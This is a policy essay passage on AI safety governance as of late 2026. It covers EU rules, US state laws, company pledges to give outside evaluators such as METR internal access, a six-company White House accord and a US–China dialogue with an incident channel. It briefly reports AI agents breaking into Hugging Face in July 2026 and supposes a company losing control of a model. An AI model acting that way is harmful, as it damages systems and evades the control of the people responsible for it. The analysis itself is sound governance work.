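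European lawmakers settled the main rules of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments did not cause them. The EU began with six members and strict obligations, so the Act is a point in favour of starting deep, though a rather indirect one. The EU spent decades building the court and the Commission that make such a law enforceable, and the founders of a new AI agreement would have neither.

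In the United States, states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, and that new California laws, signed in October 2026, set up a process for validating AI auditors. If other states accepted auditors that California had validated, they could require audits without working out who is qualified.

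California and New York apply provisions of their AI laws only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare, which adds that start-ups dispute how much the threshold spares them. Unlike a new member of an international agreement, a developer that grows past the threshold is covered automatically, so nobody has to persuade it to join or vote on its admission. The laws have also spread by imitation, because New York's governor modelled the final version of the RAISE Act on California's law.

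These measures are deeper than Seoul in enforcement but only somewhat deeper in what they require, because companies still mostly choose their own limits under the state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the state bills and now thinks they are not enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other risks. A government agency could block a model that failed. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluation and internal risk management, but President Trump has preferred what he calls self-policing.

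These laws are also not agreements between countries, because no government adopted one in exchange for another government's promise. A Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe or the United States can ignore all of them.

### The evaluators and the accord

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two sets of company promises followed in September. On 12 September Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

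Anthropic carried out its pledge fairly quickly. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

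METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the added depth comes from wider access and the right to publish. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which weakens their independence, and it could presumably end the arrangement. Still, METR can now contradict the company using information that no outsider had before, which goes further than anything in the Seoul text.

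OpenAI has done less so far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests advanced models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

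The accord requires less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. All six had already signed the wider Seoul agreement, so the accord is a smaller agreement within that group.

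On paper, the accord's auditor and board committee go beyond Seoul's loose promises on outside scrutiny. The rest is less impressive. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already have internal safety teams, and four of the six had already accepted outside evaluation in the EU's code. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

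There may be a real trade-off between breadth and depth here. Two companies promised employee-level access. Seventeen days later, six companies accepted a looser requirement, and one of the original two then cited it to describe what it had done. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is a single case and OpenAI called its arrangement a first phase. But it does show one way a wide agreement can weaken a narrow one without changing its terms, by giving members an easier standard to cite.

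Existing law could give the accord more force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promises an audit and skips it might be accused of deception. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court could then hold those companies to the accord's standard. Antitrust law might instead weaken the accord, since plaintiffs have already sued companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development.

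The accord has no procedure for admitting anyone else. The administration's earlier efforts were hardly more open. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, and in August leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A small group that wants to grow has to let outsiders read the rules they would be accepting.

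### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The only new step that includes China is the least demanding. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Neither announcement commits its government to limit, test or disclose anything.

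The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. During the same visit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

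The dialogue fits neither order well. It is shallow and has only two members, though those two countries are home to most of the leading developers. The closest precedent may be the hot line of 1963, which came shortly before the partial test ban. But American and Soviet negotiators had already discussed a test ban for years before the hot line, and nobody has reported comparable talks on AI.

| Step | Who is covered | What it adds | Enforcement | Status in late November 2026 |
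|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Developers offering models in the EU | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | A detailed way to meet the EU rules | Through the AI Act | Voluntary, in use |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly large developers | Frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois | State penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 |
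| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside access to internal information | None by government | Voluntary; under way at Anthropic, partial at OpenAI |
| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor and board committee | None | Voluntary, signed |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talks and an incident channel | None | Announced |

### Certifying countries

None of these steps gives a government much reason to adopt safety rules of its own. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a system that would give governments a stronger reason. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, because national regulators already have the legal power to demand documents and punish violations.

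Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in making them. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other materials for AI. To be certified, a country might have to apply both restrictions itself, so each new member would increase the pressure on countries still outside.

Whether other countries join the club depends much more on how much its founders buy from them than on how many founders there are. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports that rely on AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion. If certified countries buy a fifth of these exports, it would lose $2 billion in sales by staying out, so it stays out. If they buy two-fifths, it would lose $4 billion, so it does better to comply.

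Trager and colleagues drew on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, is an example of deep then broad. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 with a small membership, and it wrote detailed recommendations on how governments should police their banks. More than 200 jurisdictions have since promised to follow them, largely because banks are suspicious of customers from countries on the task force's lists. The task force's 2022 review found that about three-quarters of countries had adequate laws, but many of them struggled to make the laws work. An AI certifier could have the same trouble telling whether countries enforce the rules they have adopted.

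The import ban would also be hard to apply. In 2023 one could imagine a limited class of goods made with AI. But as more companies use AI for design, accounting and customer service, the ban would grow to cover almost everything a country sells, making the threat stronger but less believable.

A more immediate difficulty is that the scheme has no obvious founder. The EU has the law and a large market, but if the United States stayed out, the EU would have to threaten the country where the biggest AI developers are based. The American government controls access to the chips, but it restricts sales to China to stay ahead, and China cannot regain access by adopting better safety rules. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led statement on AI supply chains, is also about economic security. Its members already cooperate on supply and might one day make access to chips depend on safety standards,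 but they would first have to agree that safety is worth losing some customers for.

O'Keefe made a similar case for a club of allies in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Its members would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits with others, and deny the necessary chips to countries that refused to do the same. The offer of benefits makes the plan easier to defend than one that only punishes, though poorer countries would still join on terms others had written.

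### Starting with China

The case for including China from the start is that a club of allies might leave out one of the two countries whose developers matter most. American companies bound by a strict rule would then lose business to Chinese competitors that were not. Chinese nuclear weapons have complicated arms control between Washington and Moscow in a similar way. A club that begins by withholding chips may also convince Chinese officials that safety is an excuse for holding their country back. They had some reason to think so in autumn 2026, when Washington tightened its chip restrictions within days of the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected this to strain relations.

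Some researchers have recently looked for obligations that rivals could accept. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of joint research would give away secrets or help a rival build more dangerous systems. They thought verification methods and shared protocols were among the safer subjects. This supports a gradual approach, and verification is a sensible start because any stricter agreement would need it.

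*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes strict limits immediately. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and track chips to check that nobody exceeded the cap. It would start with a deep agreement among the members that matter most and bring in others afterwards. This answers the objection about leaving China out, but it requires the two governments to agree on the kind of rule that one of them rejected in Shenzhen.

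In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared a single strong institution with a collection of separate ones. They warned that requiring strong commitments from everyone could keep powerful states out. Weakening the commitments to include a powerful state is also risky, because that state may still leave. Their example was the Paris climate agreement, which negotiators designed partly so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left. Separate agreements might let reluctant powers accept some obligations while refusing others. But governments can also choose the weakest forum, and an institution founded too early may lock in a poor design.

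Events since then support both warnings. The United States refused to sign the Paris AI statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, which required nothing of it on severe risks. China took part at Bletchley, was missing from both Seoul texts, and now talks to Washington through a separate channel. In 2025 it signed the Paris statement that the United States and Britain refused, and in Shenzhen it was Xi who asked for coordination, so China is not always the reluctant state that a strict club has to leave out. But a government can safely call for rules when it expects its rival to block them.

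The incident channel may offer a modest way to find out how serious either government is about cooperation. If a company in one country lost control of a model and no other country noticed, reporting it would be embarrassing and might reveal something about the company's technology. If its government reported the incident anyway, the other side would learn more about that government's intentions than it could from another joint statement.
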